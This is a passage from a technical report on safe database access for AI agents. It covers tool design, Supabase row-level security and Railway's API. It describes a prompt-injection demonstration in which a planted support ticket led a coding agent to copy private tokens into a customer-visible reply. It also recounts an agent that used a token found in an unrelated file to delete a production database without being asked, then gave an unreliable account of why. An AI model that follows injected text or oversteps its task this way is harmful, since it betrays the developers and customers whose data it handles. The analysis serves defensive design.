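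Narrow tools can also make an agent more accurate. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) compared three servers for a sample database of a film rental shop. The first had one tool that ran any SQL. The second had four general tools, such as `search_films`, that roughly mirrored the tables. The third had five tools for particular business questions, such as `film_stock`, with the joins and the shop's rules written into their SQL. Four small models, with three to eight billion parameters, tried 17 tasks three times each.

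| Server | Average score | Fully correct runs | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any SQL | 0.666 | 33% | 11,858 |
| General tools | 0.605 | 31% | 9,372 |
| Tools for business questions | 0.939 | 85% | 3,582 |

The general tools did slightly worse than open SQL, probably because the model had to do the joins itself, as with Block's first set of tools for Linear.

Bogliolo also wrote the framework and the tools, and the tasks closely match what the best tools do, so the 0.939 measures how well the tools work when someone has anticipated the question. The models were also far weaker than the best current ones, which write SQL much more reliably. Bogliolo recommends the design for routine requests but not for open-ended analysis. When no tool covers a request, the user has to wait for an engineer to write one.

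### One tool for each kind of SQL statement

*BridgeScope*, by Weng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, lets the model write its own SQL but gives it a separate tool for each kind of statement, such as `select`, `insert` and `update`. Each tool runs only its own kind of statement. The agent receives a tool only if the user has the matching privilege on at least one table, so an agent for a user who may only read gets `select` and no tool for writing.

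When the model retrieves the database structure, BridgeScope labels each table with the operations the user may perform on it. Users can also hide tables, such as one with salaries, or block tools they don't want an agent to use. Before running a statement, BridgeScope checks the tables in it against the user's privileges and these restrictions.

This division is finer than Block's, where one tool ran every mutation. A user could let an agent add rows freely but require confirmation before it deleted any.

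To test the design, Weng and colleagues extended BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn English questions into SQL. Of the 300 tasks in their version, 150 read data and 50 each insert, update and delete it. They ran agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 4, both since overtaken by newer models, with BridgeScope and with a baseline adapted from the official Postgres server. The baseline had one tool for reading the database's structure and one for running any SQL.

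Accuracy was similar with both sets of tools, so dividing the SQL did not make the tasks harder. The costs differed mainly when the user lacked permission for the task. The table gives the average number of tokens per task:

| User's privileges and task | GPT-4o, BridgeScope | GPT-4o, baseline | Claude 4, BridgeScope | Claude 4, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, reading | 7,359 | 7,282 | 10,102 | 9,803 |
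| All, writing | 6,543 | 6,746 | 14,652 | 15,111 |
| Read-only, writing | 3,072 | 6,391 | 2,194 | 12,109 |
| Unrelated tables only, reading | 3,585 | 5,124 | 4,515 | 6,496 |
| Unrelated tables only, writing | 3,292 | 5,091 | 4,632 | 7,093 |

On tasks the user lacked permission to do, BridgeScope reduced model calls by 23% to 71% and tokens by 30% to 82%. The largest reductions came when Claude 4 was asked to write data for a user with read-only access. BridgeScope gave it no tool for writing, so it could stop at once, whereas with the baseline it could plan the change and write the SQL before the database rejected it.

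BridgeScope also has separate tools for starting, committing and rolling back a transaction. If a task needs two changes and the second fails, a rollback undoes the first. Agents with these tools started a transaction whenever they changed data, while agents with the baseline rarely did, although they could have sent the same command as ordinary SQL.

BridgeScope also has a tool that passes data between other tools without sending it through the language model. Agents with BridgeScope completed all 30 tasks that involved training prediction models on a table of 20,000 rows. Agents with the baseline completed none, because the table did not fit in the language model's context window.

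These results are stronger evidence of lower costs than of security. Weng and colleagues report that BridgeScope stopped every forbidden operation they tried, but they don't say how many they tried or give results for prompt injection. The `select` tool still takes SQL as text, so the database's own privileges are needed to block any write hidden in a function call. BridgeScope chooses its tools based on the privileges of the account it uses, so an agent connected as an administrator receives all of them except those someone has blocked.

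## Row-level security and a credential that ignores it: the Supabase demonstration

An agent with a read-only role may still see too much. Row-level security can limit it to certain rows through rules called policies. Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases for app developers, relies heavily on these policies because many apps built on it let users' browsers query the database almost directly. In March 2025, a scan of such apps found 170 with missing or inadequate policies. In July, another team showed that sound policies don't protect private data from an agent whose credential bypasses them.

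### One policy and two users

In a conventional web app, the browser sends requests to a server program, which checks them and queries the database. An app on Supabase doesn't need that program. Its browser code can send a request such as `GET /rest/v1/tasks?select=*` to Supabase's Data API, which translates it into SQL that reads every column of the `tasks` table. The caller chooses the table, columns and filters, so the interface is closer to a query language than to the fixed endpoint its address resembles.

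Each request carries a key that anyone can copy from the browser code. Supabase makes this key public by design and relies on database roles to control access. Requests from visitors who haven't logged in run under the role `anon`, and those from logged-in users run under `authenticated`. A third role, `service_role`, is for the developer's own servers. It has full access and bypasses every policy.

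Suppose an app's `tasks` table holds three rows:

| id | user_id | title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Renew passport |
| 2 | Alice | Call the bank |
| 3 | Bob | Book a dentist |

The developer adds this policy, adapted from Supabase's *Row Level Security*:

```
create policy "Users read their own tasks"
on tasks for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = user_id );
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the identifier of the logged-in user. Postgres adds the condition to every query that reads the table, as if the caller had written another `WHERE` clause. When Alice and Bob send the same request for all tasks, Alice receives tasks 1 and 2, and Bob receives task 3. If Bob requests task 1 by its number, he receives an empty list rather than an error.

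Because the policy belongs to the table, a caller usually can't avoid it by taking another route, as callers could with some of the GraphQL checks described earlier. By default, however, a view runs with its creator's rights and can return rows that the policies would hide. The functions described earlier that run with their owner's privileges can do the same.

A developer who turns on row-level security but writes no policies will notice at once, because the browser receives no data. If the developer never turns it on, the app works normally, but any role with rights to the table can read or change every row. On older projects, Supabase automatically granted those rights on each new table, even to visitors who hadn't logged in.

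### Missing policies in apps built with Lovable

Lovable generates web apps from plain-language descriptions and most often connects them to Supabase. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes examining one of these apps, Linkable, which turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Palmer obtained about 500 email addresses by changing a request to fetch the whole table of users.

Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. For each request that a page sent to an outside service, the script tried to fetch all the data instead. It found 303 endpoints with inadequate policies in 170 of the projects (about 10.3%). These endpoints exposed names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. Some of the sample endpoint addresses belong to functions that hand out keys, which need their own access checks.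 The script never logged in or went beyond the homepages, so it probably missed other leaks. Palmer and the colleague worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same flaw in April and extracted home addresses and personal debts.

In the formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) blames apps that query the database from the browser and rely on row-level security alone. Palmer also recommends keeping sensitive and public information in separate tables, because policies cover only whole rows. Lovable disputes the finding because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. But a customer who asked for an app in plain English may not know that policies exist, and a working app gives no sign that one is missing.

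In April 2025, Lovable released a security scan that, as Palmer explains, checked whether a policy existed but not whether it was right. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, logged-in users were restricted. But a request with the login header removed ran as a logged-out visitor, who could read all the records and add new ones. Palmer added a record marked as paid without paying.

Later surveys found the same problem on a larger scale. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials, more than half of them containing personal data. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) covers a study by another security company, Crissy Field, of 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in,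 and in 7,403 those records contained email addresses. Some of this data may be public on purpose, such as blog posts.

Supabase has changed the default that made a forgotten policy dangerous. New tables now stay out of the Data API until the developer grants access (Supabase, *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically*, 2026). The change began on 30 May 2026 for new projects, and the date for existing ones is 30 October. Once a table is open, its policies can still be wrong. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, so agents may often be writing the policies too. Supabase recommends automatic tests that sign in as two users and check that neither can read or change the other's rows. A coding agent can write and run these tests, but someone still has to tell it which data is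 private.

### The support-ticket demonstration

In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated a leak that did not depend on a missing policy. The demonstration used a customer support system on Supabase, which Willison describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Customers could submit tickets and read the replies. A private table called `integration_tokens` held access tokens that no customer was allowed to see.

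Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes each participant's access. The customer's role could only create that customer's own ticket and messages. A support worker's role could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer used an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, and connected it to the database through Supabase's MCP server with the `service_role` credential.

The attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket containing an instruction for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, it read them with its SQL tool and followed the instruction. It read the private table, which held tokens, and used the same tool to add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

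This was a demonstration, not a known theft. In September 2025, Supabase wrote that no customer had reported a data leak through its MCP server.

The agent's credential permitted every statement the agent ran, so the database was not at fault. Pomerium calls the agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The developer's agent could open the token table, which a support worker who believed the same ticket could not have done. Listing tickets required no more access than the support worker had.

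Willison calls the underlying conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Most such attacks combine several MCP servers, but here one SQL tool met all three.

### Supabase's reply and its new defaults

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published two months later, describes the defenses the company had tried. Its server wraps query results in a warning that tells the model not to follow commands in the data. Supabase tested this on weaker models, which are easier to trick, and also tried classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures lowered the risk but did not remove it, and its documentation in May 2026 still described the warning as "not foolproof".

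Supabase also replied that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". That is correct, since Postgres applied the policies to every role subject to them, but it would not have helped the developer, because `service_role` is exempt.

Supabase's main advice was to never connect an agent to production data. The demonstration would have leaked nothing valuable from a development database filled with invented data. But the post concedes that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their production database. Supabase has since moved toward using agents in production too. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) presents scheduled agents that check production projects for errors and slow queries, partly with a tool that runs read-only SQL on logs. These agents have a narrower job than handling customers' tickets, but logs can also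 contain text that strangers chose, such as the web addresses they requested.

Supabase also recommends that users approve each tool call by hand. In the demonstration, an attentive developer might have wondered why a request to list tickets led to a query on the token table. But the company expects users to tire of approving calls, and warns that part of a call may be off screen.

Its defaults have changed since the demonstration, but mostly for developers who choose the new options:

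| | July 2025 | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL through the MCP server | Can write unless the developer selects read-only mode | The same, but a scoped token without write permission makes it read-only |
| Reach of an access token | Everything its owner's account can do | Chosen projects and permissions, or everything with an old-style token |
| New tables | In the Data API automatically | Outside it until the developer grants access |

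Before the demonstration became widely known, Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only connection to a single project. Willison welcomed this but wanted much clearer warnings about prompt injection. A year later, Supabase's sample configuration on GitHub still used an address without these restrictions, which lets the agent write to every project in the organization. Addresses copied from Supabase's dashboard include the restrictions.

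Tokens took longer to fix. Supabase (2026) introduced scoped tokens to a small group of users in August, but the tokens did not yet work with the MCP server, so anyone connecting an agent with a token had to give it full access. Supabase's changelog dates the general release, which covers the MCP server, to 6 October. According to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), the server now checks the token's permissions at every tool call. Existing unscoped tokens still work, and developers can still create new ones.

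### What would have stopped the leak

The outcomes below follow from how the demonstration worked, not from experiments. Each row changes only one part of the set-up.

| Change | Would the tokens reach the ticket? | What an attacker might still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only SQL tool | No | The tokens, if the agent has another way to send text out |
| Support worker's role | No | Other customers' tickets |
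| Ticket author's credential | No | Text the model still holds from another customer's session |
| Separate agents that exchange free text | Possibly | Anything the querying agent can read |
| Separate agents that exchange only checked values | No | Results of a permitted query, if the code doesn't check who owns the record |
| Typed tools for listing and answering tickets | No | Other customers' tickets |

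In read-only mode, Supabase's server runs SQL as a Postgres user that can't write, which is a stronger safeguard than the text filters that failed in other servers. The mode also disables tools that make changes, such as the one that deploys new functions. The agent could still read the tokens, but it couldn't add them to the ticket. However, a coding agent often has other ways to send text out, such as commenting on a public GitHub issue. Read-only mode would also prevent the agent from answering tickets, so it suits a developer who only wants to read them.

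Running the agent under the support worker's existing role would have been an easy way to protect the tokens. But that role can read every customer's tickets, and an attacker could ask for those instead. If the agent's queries ran as the ticket's author, Postgres would return only rows that the author could already read.

Supabase now offers something similar for customers' own agents. Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher (2026), in *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server*, describe typed tools that run with the access token of the customer who logged in. A tool for listing unfinished tasks, adapted to the table above, could use this query:

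```
supabase
  .from('tasks')
  .select('id, title')
  .eq('done', false)
  .limit(20)
```

The query doesn't mention a user, but with Alice's token it returns only her tasks, because the policy adds a condition that filters by user. The same code could return anyone's tasks with the `service_role` key, or in an app without policies, like those Palmer found. Limiting the credential therefore protects data only as well as the policies do.

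This approach fits the demonstration awkwardly, because the developer wanted to see tickets from several customers. The program would have to open a separate session for each author and clear the model's context in between. Otherwise, an instruction in Bob's ticket could make the agent repeat something it had read in Alice's. Row-level security can't prevent that, because the text has already left the database.

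The work could be split between two agents, one that reads tickets but has no access to SQL and another that writes SQL but never sees tickets. To handle the developer's request, a program could fetch the latest tickets with a fixed query and pass them to the reading agent to summarise. An injected instruction might distort the summary, but the reading agent would have no tool to fetch the tokens.

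The separation is harder to maintain when a ticket's contents determine what to look up. If a customer asks where an order is, for example, a free-text summary from the reading agent can carry the injected instruction to the agent with SQL access. If the reading agent can pass only an order number and a request type from a short list, ordinary code can check both and confirm that the order belongs to the customer. Supabase recommends a more general design called CaMeL, in which one model plans the work and a second, quarantined model handles untrusted text. This design requires control over the whole agent, which a developer using Cursor doesn't have.

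If the agent has only two typed tools, `list_latest_tickets` and `reply_to_ticket`, the original attack fails because neither tool can read the token table. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* reports that the company's own software for restricting agents' tools blocked a replay of the attack. That test covers one known attack, and an attacker can choose a different target.

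A reviewer could reasonably approve both tools. The first shows tickets to an agent working for staff, who are already allowed to read them, and the second posts a message in one ticket. But suppose the attacker writes an instruction in ticket 512 for the agent to copy the other customers' messages into its reply. The agent calls `list_latest_tickets`, then uses `reply_to_ticket` to post those messages in ticket 512. Both calls have valid parameters, and the support worker's role permits both.

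The developer can prevent this by not letting the model choose the ticket. The program starts a fresh session for ticket 512 and gives the model two tools, `read_this_ticket` and `reply_to_this_ticket`, neither of which accepts a ticket number. If the agent also needs the customer's orders, a third tool can fetch them using the customer's identity from the session. A staff member who wants an overview of all tickets can use another session that has the listing tool and no way to reply.

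## A deleted production database: PocketOS and Railway's GraphQL API

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database while trying to fix a minor problem. The Supabase leak, by contrast, happened in a demonstration and needed an attacker. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database at Railway, a hosting provider whose public API uses GraphQL. The agent needed only one mutation to delete the database, so the case can look like a warning against letting agents write GraphQL.

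### From a staging task to one mutation

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before release, when it found a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which stores a service's data.

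For this it needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then used curl, a command-line program for web requests, to send this mutation:

```
mutation {
  volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
}
```

The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed instructions it had broken, including one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls this a confession. The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, objects that a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from whatever is in its context, which here included the instructions. The objection is sound, so the agent's text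 is weak evidence of why it acted.

If the agent did guess, the API could have been designed to catch the mistake. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The mutation above contains only a volume's identifier. If Railway had also required the environment's name, an agent that believed it was working in staging would probably have supplied "staging", and the server could have rejected the mismatch.

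### The backups that seemed lost

Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane concluded that Railway stored the backups in the volume itself and that they were gone. PocketOS's most recent other backup was three months old. On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

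Railway gave its own account the following Tuesday. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, in addition to any backups they schedule. The API call had also triggered the deletion of the scheduled backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway restored the data that Sunday.

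In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. By then, PocketOS had worked from its old backup for about two days (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). Crane's demand that hosting companies publish recovery times addresses this delay, because customers can't plan around a backup unless they know it exists and how to request it.

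A recent copy had therefore survived, contrary to Crane's claim, but Crane was right that PocketOS could not reach it. The Daily WTF also partly blames PocketOS, for leaving a powerful token in a file and for no longer keeping recent backups outside Railway.

### A token for domains that could delete databases

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it had unlimited rights. That was an exaggeration, because Railway had four kinds of credential, and still has:

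| Credential | What it reaches | Could it have deleted PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if made for PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if made for production |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects a user chooses to share, as viewer, member or admin | Only if the user shared that project at a level that allows deletion |

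The token in the file was an account token, the broadest kind. A narrower one might not have prevented the deletion, because none of the three ordinary token types limits which operations its holder may run. If the domains belonged to the production environment, PocketOS would have needed a production token to manage them. The Daily WTF went through the steps of creating a project token and concluded that one for production could both change domain settings and delete volumes.

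In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, who wanted read-only access, a reply explains that tokens should inherit their user's access. As a partial workaround, a company could therefore invite a separate user with a lesser role and give the agent that user's token. Another user in the thread asked for a proper read-only token to use with agents.

Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the levels of access obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. An earlier version of the documentation, Railway's *Public API Reference*, did warn that a personal token gave access to all of its owner's resources. On the page, the user picks a workspace from a menu. Choosing "No workspace" creates the account token, according to Railway's *Public API*. A hurried developer could easily mistake "No workspace" for the narrowest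 option.

A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to restore it. Railway introduced this delay in August 2025. Its *Changelog #0252* (2025) promised that a deleted volume "won't vanish instantly" and didn't mention that the API worked differently.

Another customer had found this difference between the API and the dashboard eleven days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted the wrong one with `volumeDelete`. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation stated, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. The thread doesn't mention an agent or a recovery, though Railway later said it kept disaster backups for all its customers.

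Cooper told Leib that PocketOS's agent had called a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay. But less than two weeks earlier, Railway's employee had quoted the documentation for that mutation without describing it as outdated. Railway knew its API lacked the dashboard's protection but added it only after the PocketOS case.

### How far GraphQL was to blame

Suppose Railway had offered a REST endpoint instead, with the same token and the same immediate deletion. The agent could have sent this request with curl:

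```
DELETE /volumes/3d2c42fb-...
```

PocketOS would still have lost its database if Railway had offered the same deletion through a REST endpoint. Akamai's *Delete a volume* documents such an endpoint in the company's REST API for cloud servers and warns that the deletion can't be undone.

`volumeDelete` did one thing and took one identifier, so the deletion also didn't depend on the flexibility that caused problems in earlier GraphQL cases. The agent didn't combine fields, follow an unguarded route through the schema or overload the server. If Railway had accepted only trusted documents, it would still have allowed a stored version of this mutation, like the deletion of the wrong issue described earlier.

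Railway's dashboard runs on the same GraphQL API, so the safe deletion and the unsafe one used the same query language. They differed in what Railway's code did after receiving the request.

Agents have also destroyed databases by other means. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. The case apparently involved Supabase and Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Backups restored only part of the data.

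The single GraphQL endpoint did affect how much one token could do. All operations share the same address, so a token accepted there can run any of them unless the server checks permissions for each one. REST providers often tie permissions to individual endpoints. Northflank's *Delete volume backup* endpoint lists a permission for deleting backups. Akamai's endpoint requires a scope for reading and writing volumes, which a token for managing domains wouldn't need.

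Separate addresses don't guarantee that such permissions work, though. DigitalOcean, another hosting company, announced a fix for a flaw in its REST API that let callers get around their tokens' scopes. A token with permission to create servers but not tags could still create a tag by including it in the request for a new server. GraphQL servers can also check scopes for each operation, as WunderGraph's does, so Railway could have let PocketOS create a token limited to the mutations that manage domains.

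A single endpoint also makes it harder for a gateway to tell a deletion from a read, as with GitHub's two APIs. If PocketOS had sent its agents' web traffic through a proxy, a rule against the `DELETE` verb would have stopped the removal of a backup at Northflank. For Railway, the proxy would have to block particular mutations, because blocking all of them would also block domain changes. The proxy would need access to the decrypted traffic in both cases, because encryption hides both the verb and the body.

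Railway's API also makes monitoring harder because it returns status code 200 even when it refuses a request for lack of permission. A monitor that counts error codes would miss an agent trying one forbidden operation after another. GitHub's GraphQL API similarly returns 200 when a caller exceeds the hourly budget.

Request limits, such as Railway's 10,000 an hour on its Pro plan, could not stop a single deletion, and neither could GitHub's points for mutations.

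### Whether predefined tools stop an agent from "going rogue"

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead of the raw API, arguing that it offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". In *Better Rails for Agents*, De Arkland lists the seven tools the server had when Railway launched it, shortly before the PocketOS incident. None of them deleted a volume directly.

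An agent that had only tools for listing and redeploying services could not have sent `volumeDelete`. But PocketOS's agent sent its request from a shell, using a token it had found on disk, and installing the MCP server would not have removed its access to the shell or the token.

One of the seven tools, `railway-agent`, was also broad. It takes a request in plain English and passes it to Railway's own agent, which Railway describes as having a much broader set of tools. It resembles a query tool more than a typed one, since the caller can write anything in its argument. De Arkland planned to move more of the complex work into it.

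Abdelwahab explains that Railway's agent holds destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect, but another of the seven tools, `accept-deploy`, applies those pending changes. An outside agent could ask Railway's agent for a change and then accept it. Railway labels both tools as destructive, but whether a person sees a prompt as a result depends on the outside agent's client.

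A case from July 2026 shows how such a review can fail to help. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent, apparently Railway's own, to set up a program called LiteLLM next to an existing app. The agent created a new database for LiteLLM but then connected it to the production database, which LiteLLM overwrote. The task didn't require a deletion, so a reviewer would have had to notice that a setting pointed to the wrong database. The user had no backup, and Railway declined to restore the data because its policy excludes users' own actions, including those its agent takes for them.

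By December 2026, the MCP server had about 60 tools, including one that deletes a service's backups. Railway says a separate version that runs on the user's machine has a `remove_volume` tool, which first returns a preview and then requires a second call with `confirm: true`. The preview creates a chance to catch a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that a person has agreed, because the model can supply `confirm: true` itself. Railway's first MCP server avoided this problem by leaving out destructive actions, according to an old copy of Railway's introduction to it.

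The credential behind these tools has also become broader by default. Abdelwahab's post describes users choosing which workspaces and projects an agent may reach when they connect it through OAuth. Since September, the `railway mcp` command has instead used the developer's existing command-line login by default (Railway, *Changelog #0306*, 2026), so developers who want to pick projects have to ask for OAuth.

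Railway's standard setup for agents installs its command-line program along with the MCP server. According to Railway's documentation, the program now has a command, `railway api`, that searches the GraphQL schema for mutations and runs them with the user's login. An agent with shell access therefore no longer has to find a token in a stray file to run mutations. Railway now advises keeping the MCP server away from critical environments where possible, which is more cautious than Abdelwahab's claim.

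### Safeguards that work through any interface

Within days, Railway stopped its API from deleting volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of the volumes' backups.

A delay before deletion protects the customer whether a person, a script or an agent makes the mistake, and nobody has to predict which request will be harmful. The delay works best in the code that performs the deletion. De Arkland explains that Railway's MCP tools call the same internal functions as the dashboard and the GraphQL API, so a delay in a shared function would cover all three.

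The caller also has to know that the deletion is reversible. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume, still seeing it in the list, and repeating the command several times. Each call had succeeded but returned only `true`, without mentioning the 48-hour window for restoring the volume. An agent would probably repeat the command too. If it had deleted the wrong volume, it might not tell its user to restore it in time, especially since Railway's documentation still called the deletion permanent after the change. Including the restoration deadline in the reply would solve both problems.

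Delayed deletion can't help when a program overwrites data, as LiteLLM did. A company also needs backups that the agent's credentials can't change. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so at least one copy should be with another provider or under another account. Railway's disaster backups are a poor substitute because Railway doesn't offer restoration as a routine service. It restored PocketOS's data from them after a post that millions of people saw.

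Railway has changed less about its tokens. It has the same kinds as in April, and the three ordinary ones still can't be limited to particular operations. In August it introduced access groups, which let large customers control which employees can see which projects. But the groups don't apply to workspace tokens, which Railway's *Access groups* advises treating as equivalent to administrator access.

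In October, Railway invalidated all API and project tokens created before an unrelated attack on its systems, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026). The attackers had broken in and decrypted some customers' stored variables, affecting at most 1.85% of workspaces, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The invalidation would have disabled any forgotten token like the one at PocketOS, but a developer can create another just as broad.

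Tokens that expire quickly reduce the danger from tokens left in forgotten files. Railway tells agent developers that its OAuth tokens last an hour. A one-hour limit does little to stop an agent that already has a valid token, since the deletion took nine seconds. It is safer to run the agent in a container with only the files it needs for its task and no production credentials. PocketOS's agent would have searched such a container for a token and found none.

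Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. An agent could look up and type the name, but a text message would work as long as the agent couldn't read it. The Daily WTF doubts that providers should add such steps, because few cloud APIs have them and a caller with the right credentials presumably intends the action. Automated scripts also rely on requests running without a person present. A provider could meet both concerns by requiring approval only for volumes that the customer has marked as production, and letting scripts delete test volumes without it.
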